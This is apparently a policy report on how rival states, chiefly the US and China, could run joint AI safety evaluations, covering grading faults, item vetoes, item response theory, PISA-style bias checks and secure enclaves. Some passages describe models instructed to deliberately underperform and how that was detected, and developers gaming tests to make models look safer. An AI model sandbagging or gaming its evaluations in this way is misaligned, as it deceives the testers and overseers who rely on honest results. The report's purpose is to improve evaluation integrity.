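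A single pass rate for these tasks is also hard to interpret, because refusing counted as a pass on a malicious task but a failure on a harmless one. France's team recommended reporting results for each kind of task separately.

The AI judges did worse than they had with chat. On average, one disagreed with human graders on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from Britain's AI Security Institute. The judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin, so testers have to measure a judge's errors in each language rather than take a fixed amount off every score.

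People also disagreed about the grading. Teams from Japan and Australia both checked the grading of the English runs, and their figures were close for most kinds of task. But on the 25 tasks that were easy to mishandle, Japan's team reported a pass rate of 28% (seven tasks) for the smaller model, while Australia's reported 12% (three tasks).

#### Settings and faults in the hacking tests

The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two more open-weight models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks, changing one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect, though the pilot had given reason to expect more. When testers doubled the amount of text an agent could process on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), the agents solved almost no extra tasks. When testers took away a programming tool, the agents usually found another way to do the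 same thing. The choice of task set mattered most. Both models solved more than half of the tasks in one set and about a tenth in the other.

Minor settings can matter a great deal or hardly at all, and testers may not know which in advance. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, did matter. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures made Model E less accurate but not Model F. The list of key findings in the same report reverses the two models, and the official summary repeats the error. Neither model was named, so the error did no harm. A similar error in a report on a rival's best model could easily lead to a diplomatic complaint.

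Faults in the tests also affected the scores. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agents had to download a file that their test machine could not reach, and every attempt failed. A search of the records found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models for every failure. A test of dangerous capabilities with the same faults would make a model look safer than it is.

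### What members agreed after San Diego

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025. The meeting confirmed the Network's new name and its concentration on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Afterwards, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed:

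- Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the test.
- They should choose between a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, depending on the purpose.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each test separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
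- Results should include estimates of uncertainty and reflect realistic conditions.
- Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

Many of these points address problems the exercises exposed. None specifies what a model should refuse to do or how much danger is acceptable.

Members left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a whole AI product instead of just the model inside it, and what testers should share. The last question would be the hardest for rival states. The pilot teams found the cause of their five-point gap only because they showed each other their code and the model's full answers.

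National interests play a part even among allies. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

### The best-practice document of July 2026

The Network completed its first guide to good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside organisations that test AI models and covers tests that software or an AI model can grade.

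The most useful advice in *Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is about making results comparable. It recommends that testers always grade different models' answers in the same way, but allows different prompts for different models if testers want to find out the most that each can do. By that standard, all three scores on the pilot's reading test could be correct, provided each institute explained what it was trying to measure.

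The guide also warns testers against adjusting their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the end. Testers should check an AI grader against people on a representative sample, run each question several times and keep complete records, including which company's servers ran the model.

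The guide does not cover safeguard tests, agent tests, assessments that need expert judgement, uplift studies, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way rather than whether it can. It also does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results.

Some of these exclusions are practical. The guide assumes that new testing organisations will begin with automated tests, and it refers readers elsewhere for advice on agents and uplift studies. The Network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance. Members had also run safeguard tests together in 2025, so the absence of such tests from the guide does little to show that members cannot cooperate on them.

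However, the guide covers only knowledge questions, one of the three main kinds of biology test. It omits refusal tests and uplift studies, so the agreement doesn't cover the hardest questions about danger. Two governments could follow every instruction, get identical scores and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

This is mildly encouraging for the US and China. The members have agreed on the least political parts of a test, and a Chinese laboratory could adopt all of the advice without joining any organization or accepting an American view of what a model should refuse. But the members took 20 months from their first exercise to produce a guide to the simplest kind of test.

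### AILuminate and its hazard categories

An industry body has gone further than the Network in writing down what a model should not do. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It sorts harmful answers into 12 categories:

- violent crimes
- non-violent crimes
- sex-related crimes
- child sexual exploitation
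- weapons that kill indiscriminately
- suicide and self-harm
- hate
- privacy
- intellectual property
- defamation
- sexual content
- specialist advice, such as medical or legal advice, from an unqualified chatbot

AILuminate is a safeguard test from the MLCommons consortium, which keeps half of the test's 24,000 English prompts secret. MLCommons has also produced a French version and, with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a trial version in Chinese.

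The Chinese version of AILuminate is useful because it tests chatbots in Chinese without applying all of the Chinese government's rules. Its categories overlap with China's national standard on discrimination, defamation and other people's rights, but none is devoted to subversion or national unity. A company in Singapore can therefore check whether its chatbot is safe in Chinese without checking whether it follows Beijing's position on Taiwan.

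Countries differ over some of AILuminate's categories, such as defamation, sexual content and intellectual property, which is evidently where the prompt about *The Waste Land* came from. They differ much less over child sexual exploitation or weapons of mass destruction, so American and Chinese testers could borrow those two categories and leave the others to national law.

For its second exercise, the Network used 400 AILuminate prompts from the categories on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. It did not use the weapons category, and none of its three exercises included a test devoted to biological or chemical weapons.

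## How a dispute over one part changes the result

When two governments disagree about one part of a test, the dispute can affect only that part's result or the results of the whole test. Much depends on how they combine the scores, and on who may remove questions and when.

### Averaging an agreed score with a disputed one

Suppose states P and Q give models X and Y the same test of biology safeguards. X scores 90 out of 100 and Y scores 60, and both states accept the result. Each state also runs a political content test with its own answer key. P prefers X's answers and scores X at 80 and Y at 20, while Q prefers Y's answers and scores X at 20 and Y at 80. Each state then averages its two scores for each model into one safety rating.

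| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Biology safeguards, both states | 90 | 60 |
| Political content, state P | 80 | 20 |
| Political content, state Q | 20 | 80 |
| Average, state P | 85 | 40 |
| Average, state Q | 55 | 70 |

P announces that X is much safer, and Q announces that Y is. The biology scores have not changed, but someone who saw only Q's rating would choose the model with the weaker safeguards against biological weapons.

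Giving politics less weight can make the two states agree on the ranking, but their ratings can still differ. If politics makes up a share *w* of Q's rating, X gets 90 − 70*w* and Y gets 60 + 20*w*. The ratings are equal when *w* is one third, and Q ranks Y first if *w* is higher. If politics counts for 10%, both states rank X first, but P gives it 89 and Q gives it 83. With a pass mark of 85, X would pass in P and fail in Q.

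P and Q can avoid this by publishing biology and politics results on separate lines. The results would then agree on biology and differ on politics. A newspaper could still average the two lines, but it would have to choose and defend the weights.

Averages cause problems even without a political dispute. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench, one of five question sets that the public ranking HELM Safety averages into a single score. Of the 398 HarmBench requests they could use, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. Copyright therefore counts nearly twice as much as chemical and biological harm in the HarmBench score.

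They also found that a single tendency to refuse could not explain which of 81 models passed which requests. They predicted the models' answers considerably better by assuming three separate tendencies, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore be good at refusing different kinds of requests.

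Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Three traits explained most of the variation between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle what the study calls contextual harm. Models that did badly on benchmarks for refusing harmful questions tended to do well on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones. Averaging the two kinds of score would partly cancel out these differences, so even the biology part of a joint test should report refusals of dangerous and harmless requests separately.

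### Vetoes over individual items

Separate lines do not help when the states disagree about the biology questions themselves. Negotiators might then let each state strike any item it objects to, which sounds fair because both have the same right.

In a hypothetical test of 100 hazard items, a model fails an item if it shows the danger, for instance by giving working instructions. Model A alone fails 15 items, model B alone fails 35, both fail 25 and neither fails the other 25. A therefore fails 40% of the items and B fails 60%.

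Now each state looks at the results and strikes the items on which only its own model failed. A's state strikes 15 and B's state strikes 35. Both models failed the same 25 of the 50 items left, so each has a failure rate of 50%. The test no longer shows that B is more dangerous. Any two models would end up with equal failure rates, because the strikes remove every item on which they behaved differently.

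A's failure rate rose from 40% to 50% when both states used their vetoes, but it would have risen further if A's state had held back. If only B's state had used its veto, A would have failed 40 of 65 items (62%) and B 25 of 65 (38%). If only A's state had used its veto, A would have failed 25 of 85 (29%) and B 60 of 85 (71%). Each state improves its own model's score by striking items, whatever its rival does, so an informal agreement to use the veto sparingly would probably not last.

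A broader veto is more dangerous. If each state could strike every item its own model failed, only the 25 that neither model failed would remain. Both models would have a failure rate of 0%, and officials could truthfully announce that both had passed a joint test without a failure.

### Item response theory

A state that objects to an item may have a good reason, because some items really are harder for one side's models than for the other's. Test designers look for such items with item response theory, a set of statistical methods first developed for testing people. CAISI uses the simplest version to compare American and Chinese models. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model succeeds at the task is

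p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If a model with an ability of 2 attempts a task with a difficulty of 1, the difference is 1 and p is about 73%. On a task with a difficulty of 3, the same model succeeds about 27% of the time.

Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so CAISI estimated them for its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It recorded how 35 models did on the tasks in 16 benchmarks, then calculated the values that best fit all the results. A task is rated difficult if even strong models fail it, and a model is rated strong if it solves difficult tasks.

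CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's equation has no term for where a model comes from, so it treats a task as equally difficult for all models, American or Chinese. When this assumption is wrong, the task shows differential item functioning, meaning that equally able models from different groups perform differently on it.

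Suppose a question about repairing a boiler includes a fault code that only one American manufacturer uses. An American model and a Chinese model both have an ability of 1, and the question has a difficulty of 1, so both should succeed half the time. If the code makes the question one unit harder for the Chinese model, its chance of success falls to 27%, even though it is equally able at boiler repair.

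A low overall score is not evidence of this kind of bias, because the model may just be less able. To detect the bias, testers have to compare how models of equal ability perform on each item.

### How PISA handles biased items

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has long faced this problem in its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares what 15-year-olds know. The 2025 edition includes data from 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*. In science, students in the Chinese regions of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang averaged 597 points and American students averaged 502, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*.

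The two countries therefore already accept a common test that lets anyone compare them, though much less depends on it than on a test of dangerous AI. China also enters only some of its regions, and that choice affects the comparison, as would a government's choice of which AI models to submit.

PISA's organisers look for biased items before and after the test. National experts review the questions at several stages. OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* explains that 68 national centres rated how relevant the final items in the 2022 mathematics test were to students' preparedness for life. On average, they rated 81% of the items highly relevant and 2% not relevant. The organisers also try out items in an international field trial before choosing the final set, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment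 2025*.

After the test, statisticians use an equation like CAISI's, but with a second value for each item that measures how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes the procedure. The statisticians first give each item the same values in every country and language. Then, for each group of students, they compare the share who answered correctly at each ability level with the share the equation predicts.

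They measure the gap with two statistics. The first averages the signed differences, which shows whether the item was harder or easier for that group than it should have been. The second averages the squared differences, so a gap among weak students cannot cancel out an opposite gap among strong ones.

If an item fits a group badly, the statisticians usually estimate separate values for that group, and only rarely discard the group's answers to the item. In the boiler example, they would give the item a difficulty of 2 for Chinese models and 1 for everyone else. The item would still help to compare Chinese models with each other, but not with American ones. The statisticians start with the worst-fitting items and lower the amount of misfit they allow in steps, so that as many items as possible keep the same values for all groups.

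This works well as long as most items remain common. In the 2022 mathematics test, more than 85% of items kept their international values in 115 of the 125 groups. The worst case was Viet Nam's reading test, where the statisticians gave 34 of the 87 items separate values. OECD concluded that it could not firmly link Viet Nam's reading scores to the international scale.

PISA's method has an advantage over a veto. It applies the same statistical rule to every country, so a state cannot remove an item just by complaining about it. American and Chinese testers could agree on the rule, and on how many common items a comparison needs, before either side knew which items would misfit.

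### What the statistics cannot detect

These methods compare each item with the rest of the test, so they cannot detect a bias that affects every item equally. Suppose every item is one unit harder for Chinese models, perhaps because Americans wrote the whole test in English. The results would be the same as if the Chinese models were one unit less able, because θ − (δ + 1) equals (θ − 1) − δ.

Models that deliberately underperform pose the same problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment in which researchers told models to do this. When a model did badly only on certain categories of question, the researchers could detect it from its pattern of answers in 90% of runs. A model that did badly on everything looked like an ordinary model with a different ability. The researchers could detect most of those cases too, but only by comparing the model with its own earlier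 results.

A joint test would likewise need evidence from outside the test. Running the test in both English and Chinese would not easily provide it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) points out that the usual check for biased items requires matching groups on ability, but a model's overall performance changes with the language. Testers therefore have no neutral measure of ability on which to match the English and Chinese results.

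A second weakness is the small number of test-takers. PISA asked most countries to sample 6,300 students in 2022, whereas a joint test might include ten models from each country. Models from the same company also share data and training methods, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated students would.

Stewart and colleagues had this problem when they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Models from the two companies behaved differently on a handful of HarmBench items despite having the same overall tendency to refuse. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on the kind of refusal each item involved. The items may therefore have looked biased mainly because HarmBench mixes several subjects, although they could not rule out real differences between the companies. Both companies are American, so a gap between American and Chinese models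 on a few items would not by itself be a sign of national bias.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) had results from far more models, so they could measure how much such items matter. Different owners had built these thousands of models from five families, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Zheng and Yang scored the models on five benchmarks, then again on the half of each benchmark that least favoured any family. The overall rankings hardly changed.

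Models with close scores changed places more often. On four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other switched order, compared with 11–25% when Zheng and Yang used random halves instead. On the fifth benchmark, the choice of items made no more difference than chance. No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so these results are not evidence of a general bias for or against Chinese models.

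A sensible rule for a joint test would be to call models tied if their scores are within a point of each other. By that rule, Beam and GLM-5.2 tied on the pathogen test.

The statistics also cannot show whether a question is worth asking. A question about the history of the microscope might be equally hard for American and Chinese models but reveal nothing about weapons. A question about Taiwan would probably produce a large difference between the two groups, but the statistics could not show which group answered better.

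### Choosing which tests to run

States can also dispute a result by choosing different tests, even if they don't object to any of the questions. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI published its scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on the same tests. The cyber score for V4 Pro is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

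| Benchmark | Subject | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

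The models look about equal in the first three rows, but DeepSeek looks well behind in the last three. The numbers in both sets of rows are correct. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Most of the six-month disagreement therefore probably came from the choice of tests.

DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on public test questions or very similar ones. That would fit its weaker results on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions only a few outside parties may have seen. But it also did badly on the public hacking test, so it may simply have been worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that testers cannot assume a benchmark measures the same thing in each model, because developers fine-tune models to different degrees and on different data.

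#### Why testers should choose before seeing results

Suppose two equally good models take ten tests, and chance alone decides which comes out ahead on each. Each model will lead on about five. A developer that has seen the results can publish only its five wins and appear to have the better model. If the developer had to name five tests in advance, it would have only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five.

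CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to suit the results. But a tester can still favour one side by choosing subjects in which that side is strong. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber skills, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This is reasonable, but a Chinese tester could have given more weight to mathematics and science, committed to those weights in advance, and found a smaller gap. Rival states therefore need to choose the tests together before testing begins.

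A joint exercise also needs a rule for changing its tests. When CAISI reported on GLM-5.2 in July, it had added ExploitBench, which tests attacks on part of the Chrome browser, and its table of results no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Testers have to replace old tests as models improve, but a state might reasonably suspect a change that came just after its best model was released.

The choice of prompt can also change the result. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. A rival that wanted to make the model look worse could have left the prompt out without disclosing it.

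Finally, the states should agree on how to express a gap. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' best models at around 3%, the lowest on record. A gap in percent can look smaller than one in months even when the two are consistent. If one model solves 97% of the tasks in a test and another solves 94%, they are three points apart, but the second fails twice as often.

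### Designs that limit the damage

Separating disputed content from agreed content prevents the averaging problem. If both states write items, it is harder for either to slant the test, and if they strike test items early, their vetoes lose most of their harm. A joint test could use all three designs.

#### A common core with national annexes

The common core contains only items that both states accept. Each state can add an annex with its own questions and answer key, which it publishes under its own name. In the example of X and Y, the core would include the biology scores of 90 and 60. Each state's political scores would appear in its own annex and would not be averaged with the biology scores.

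PISA already does something like this. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, 22 countries and economies also tested their students' English in 2025. They gave this optional test to a separate sample of students, so it did not interfere with the main one. AI testers could likewise run annex questions in separate sessions.

A state could use its annex as a veto by moving every awkward biology question out of the core. The two sides could prevent this by agreeing in advance on the number of core questions for each skill. A state that removed a question about troubleshooting a failed experiment, for example, would then have to accept another question on the same skill.

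The core could be small. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes three tests of 25 questions each that gave nearly the same estimates of models' traits as the full set of more than 5,000. But the researchers chose those 75 questions after seeing how other models had answered them. The US and China could choose theirs using older models from both countries, much as PISA uses its field trial, and keep the newest models for the real test. They would have to repeat the selection from time to time, since a question that separates today's models may be too easy for next year's.

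#### Equal contributions

Each state could write half the questions. Suppose two equally capable models each score 70 on their own country's questions and 50 on the other's. Both would score 60 on an evenly split test. If one state wrote 80% of the questions, its model would score 66 and its rival's would score 54.

Having each state write half the questions cancels the home advantage only if that advantage is about the same size on both sides. Publishing separate scores for the two halves would only partly help. If a model led by 20 points on one half and trailed by 20 on the other, readers would know that it mattered who wrote the questions, but not which state had written slanted ones, or whether both had.

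Splitting the questions equally between the two countries would be useless for political content. If half the questions came from P and half from Q, models X and Y would both score 50, even though their answers had almost nothing in common. An equal split suits subjects such as laboratory work, where authors in both countries can agree on the right answers.

#### Strikes before any model takes the test

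If the states strike items before any model takes the test, they do not know which ones their own models will fail. Suppose each state strikes 20 of the 100 hazard items for reasons unrelated to the results, leaving 60. On average, model A will fail 24 of these (40%) and model B will fail 36 (60%), the same rates as on all 100 items. Chance would typically move the 20-point gap between them by about six points, but would very rarely erase it.

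The US already removes some PISA questions in advance, although from the questionnaire about students' lives and not from the test itself. *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study* (2023) lists questions that American officials planned to delete because they were irrelevant in the US or problematic to ask there.

If the states could not agree on which items to remove, they could publish results for each state's preferred items. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, has done this for years. It asks each country which items do not suit its curriculum, then scores every country on each country's remaining items. The choice of items has made little difference to the rankings, probably because countries reject items for what they cover and not for how their students did on them.

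The same approach would expose a state that had removed hazard items because of the results. Model A's failure rate would be 29% on its own state's list, 62% on the rival's and 40% on the full test, so anyone could see that the removals had determined which model looked safer.

A state could also cheat on early strikes. Anyone who has the draft questions can try them privately on a domestic model, and American testers could also try them on open-weight Chinese models. A cap on the number of strikes would limit the effect of cheating. If both states had secretly run the hazard items but could strike only five each, A would fail 35 of the remaining 90 (39%) and B would fail 55 (61%), almost the same rates as before.

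## Sharing a test without giving away dangerous knowledge

Two governments must both be able to read a test's questions before they can agree on a common core or strike the ones they object to. If the test measures dangerous abilities, both may refuse to share the questions. A question about why a virus culture died, for example, shows where specialists expect a beginner to get stuck. A hacker could also use the same prompts that testers use to bring out a model's best hacking.

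### What a shared test could give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks of working on AI safety with a rival. The work could make the world's most advanced AI more powerful, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

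Tests do little to advance AI directly, because they measure a model without improving it. Developers may compete for a high score on a hard benchmark, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that this competition could be useful if the benchmark rewarded safety.

A more serious worry is that sharing a test could help the rival improve its own models. Developers can build the techniques testers use to draw out a model's abilities into their own products. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their models. A scoring method could also help a laboratory that wanted a model to be good at breaking into networks, because it would need some way to tell whether each new version was better than the last.

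Whether a test exposes other secrets depends on its subject. To find out whether AI could help someone attack a country's power grid, testers may need to know where the grid is weak. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid this problem by testing for false or biased content instead. That would protect secrets but create a political problem for the US and China.

The chance of sabotage depends on how closely the two sides cooperate. Writing a set of questions together gives a saboteur little to attack, but in a joint exercise each side may get special access to the other's models and testing systems, which it could use to plant a backdoor.

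Bucknall and colleagues judged two other kinds of work easier for rivals to share. The first is research on verification, or ways to check a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Verification can reveal very little beyond the claim itself. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The second is writing protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know. Evaluations are riskier because they are meant to discover something new, often about the most dangerous things a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues still do not advise rivals to avoid evaluations, and they think sharing general testing software such as Inspect carries little risk of exposing secrets.

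RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds an objection that applies even if no secret leaks. If good testing made Chinese AI more reliable, China might use it in more military systems, where a remaining fault could start a crisis. American officials had a similar worry about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The US shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s but later decided against helping Pakistan with them, partly because it feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

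China's researchers would probably discover most American testing methods on their own. RAND accepts this but replies that a lead of a few months could still matter. In cyber, the lead is now about that size. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The US therefore has a smaller lead to protect, but a technique that saved a Chinese laboratory one month would now close a larger share of the gap.

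### How developers could misuse the questions

A developer can use a test of hacking to train a model to hack. The developer lets the model try each task many times, has the grader mark the attempts, and adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. This works best with thousands of tasks and automatic grading. A few hundred questions that experts mark by hand would be much less useful for training. Automatic grading also makes a test cheap and consistent, so the tests that are easiest for two governments to run in the same way may be the most dangerous to hand over.

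Giving questions to developers can also spoil the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, but a developer that knows the questions can also make it look safer by training it to answer them wrongly or refuse them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the risk of developers making models look safer as an important reason for secrecy.

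When a tester uses a closed model over the internet, every question passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can get the questions without anyone stealing them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that some developers offer not to keep this data, but that testers may have no way to check. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning test used a "semi-private" set of questions for OpenAI's o3 and held back their fully secret set.

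Bucknall, Trager and Osborne compare the problem with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI developer would not need such software to cheat, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

Testers and developers may each want to see things that the other has good reason to hide. A tester may want access to some of the developer's secrets, which include the model's weights (its learned parameters) and how the developer trained it. The developer may want to watch the tester to make sure that nobody is stealing the model.

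### Sharing methods but not questions

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries share how they run tests without revealing the questions they use. They could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safeguards, and how to replace some human attackers with AI models. For laboratory studies, they could compare safety rules and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones. Each country would keep its specific tactics, elicitation methods, and biological and chemical knowledge to itself. Anything that required access to a model's inner workings would be off limits.

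This would remove most of the danger, but the result would probably no longer be a joint test. American and Chinese testers could follow the same instructions and write tests of very different difficulty. If each side then reported that its best model had scored 60%, nobody could tell whether the models were equally capable.

The two sides could link their tests without revealing any questions if each ran its own set on the same open-weight models and they compared the scores. Suppose three such models score 30, 45 and 60 on the American questions and 40, 55 and 70 on the Chinese ones. The Chinese set is then about ten points easier, so a score of 75 on it corresponds to about 65 on the American set. If the two sets ranked the models differently, that would suggest the sets were measuring different things. The testers would need more than three models to be confident.

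Two tests linked in this way would be joint in a useful sense because their scores would be comparable. But neither government could check the other's questions for mistakes or bias. Canada's institute spotted the invalid copyright question in the allied exercises only because it could read the question.

Elicitation is harder to keep out of a joint test, because extra work on prompts can raise a score by several points, as the allied reading test showed. If each government hides its best methods, some of the difference between their scores will come from the testers. A reasonable compromise would be to share the basic conditions, such as the number of attempts, the time limit and the tools, and keep unusual prompts private. Each side could then publish one score under the common conditions and, optionally, a second using its own methods.

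Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing a technique's safety benefits against its capability gains. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the US would probably want even its adversaries to have it. This approach works well for some parts of a test, such as a procedure for checking an AI grader against human graders, which makes results more reliable and gives a model no new abilities.

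The ratio works badly for elicitation. A prompt that brings out more hidden ability is better for testing but would also help a rival's products more, so both sides of the ratio rise together. There is also no agreed unit for "25% safer", though Sheehan offers the figures only as an illustration. Sheehan acknowledges that the line between testing for an ability and building it is sometimes fine, and would move the talks to broader approaches if the details became too risky. Sheehan also warns that America may not keep its lead in testing. If Chinese researchers make the next advance, strict sharing rules could leave American testers without it.

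### Keeping the model and the questions secret

#### A trusted third party

The simplest solution is to have a go-between run the test. The developer gives it the model, the tester gives it the questions, and it reports the score. This needs no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both governments have to believe that the go-between is neutral and competent. It would also be an obvious target for spies, since it would hold both a valuable model and a collection of dangerous questions.

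*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a variation in which the test takes place in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors could then examine a model more thoroughly than an automatic test allows, for instance by retraining it to see what abilities emerge. They might still struggle to confirm that the developer had brought the right model.

#### Secure enclaves

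A secure enclave replaces the go-between with a sealed part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of exactly what software it is running. Because outsiders can check that signature, two parties that distrust each other can use the same machine.

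Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and a tester would do this:

1. One side starts an enclave on a rented computer. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks for the signed statement and compares it with the software it expects to find.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both in encrypted form, along with any code they need.
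4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages, but a program checks that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The cloud company and the chip manufacturer would generally have to work together to read the secrets. That might reassure two American companies, but it probably wouldn't reassure Chinese officials if the chips came from Intel and Nvidia and the computer belonged to Google, because all three are subject to American law. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre.

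Existing chips may not be secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could have the resources to break into them, and that Nvidia does not design its secure mode to resist advanced physical attacks. If the weaknesses cannot be repaired, a reliable system could take several years to develop.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' technology, so that people can choose which result to believe. The US and China could run it on one American system and one Chinese system. This would make the score easier to believe, but a spy would need to break into only one of the systems to steal the model or the questions.

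Sealing a test also makes its faults harder to find. The allied institutes traced the faults in their tests by comparing code and reading the model's answers. In an enclave that releases only a score, a misnamed file could make a dangerous model look harmless without anyone noticing. The two sides could reduce this risk by first running harmless practice questions in the open, with the same software, and fixing any problems before moving to secret questions.

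#### Fingerprints of questions

Governments can also commit to a test in advance without revealing it. A program called a hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.

Before testing begins, each state publishes the fingerprints of its questions, answer key and grading software. If it later swaps a question for an easier one, the fingerprint will no longer match, so neither side could change the test after seeing its own models' results without being detected. Short answers need extra protection, because a rival could take the fingerprint of every possible answer and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each file before taking its fingerprint prevents this.

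A fingerprint shows that a question has not changed, but not whether the question was good. To check quality, the states could take a separate fingerprint of each question and let an inspector open a random sample after the test. If 20 of a state's 200 questions were deliberately useless, an inspector who opened 10 at random would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one, and opening 20 would raise that to about 89%. The state would have to retire the opened questions if it did not trust the inspector to keep them secret.

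### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of testing, ran an early trial with the British institute and Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). Once both were in the enclave, the test took less than two hours. But the questions were public, and so was the model, GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. The secrecy was also incomplete, since Anthropic could read the institute's testing code and the institute could see the model's design.

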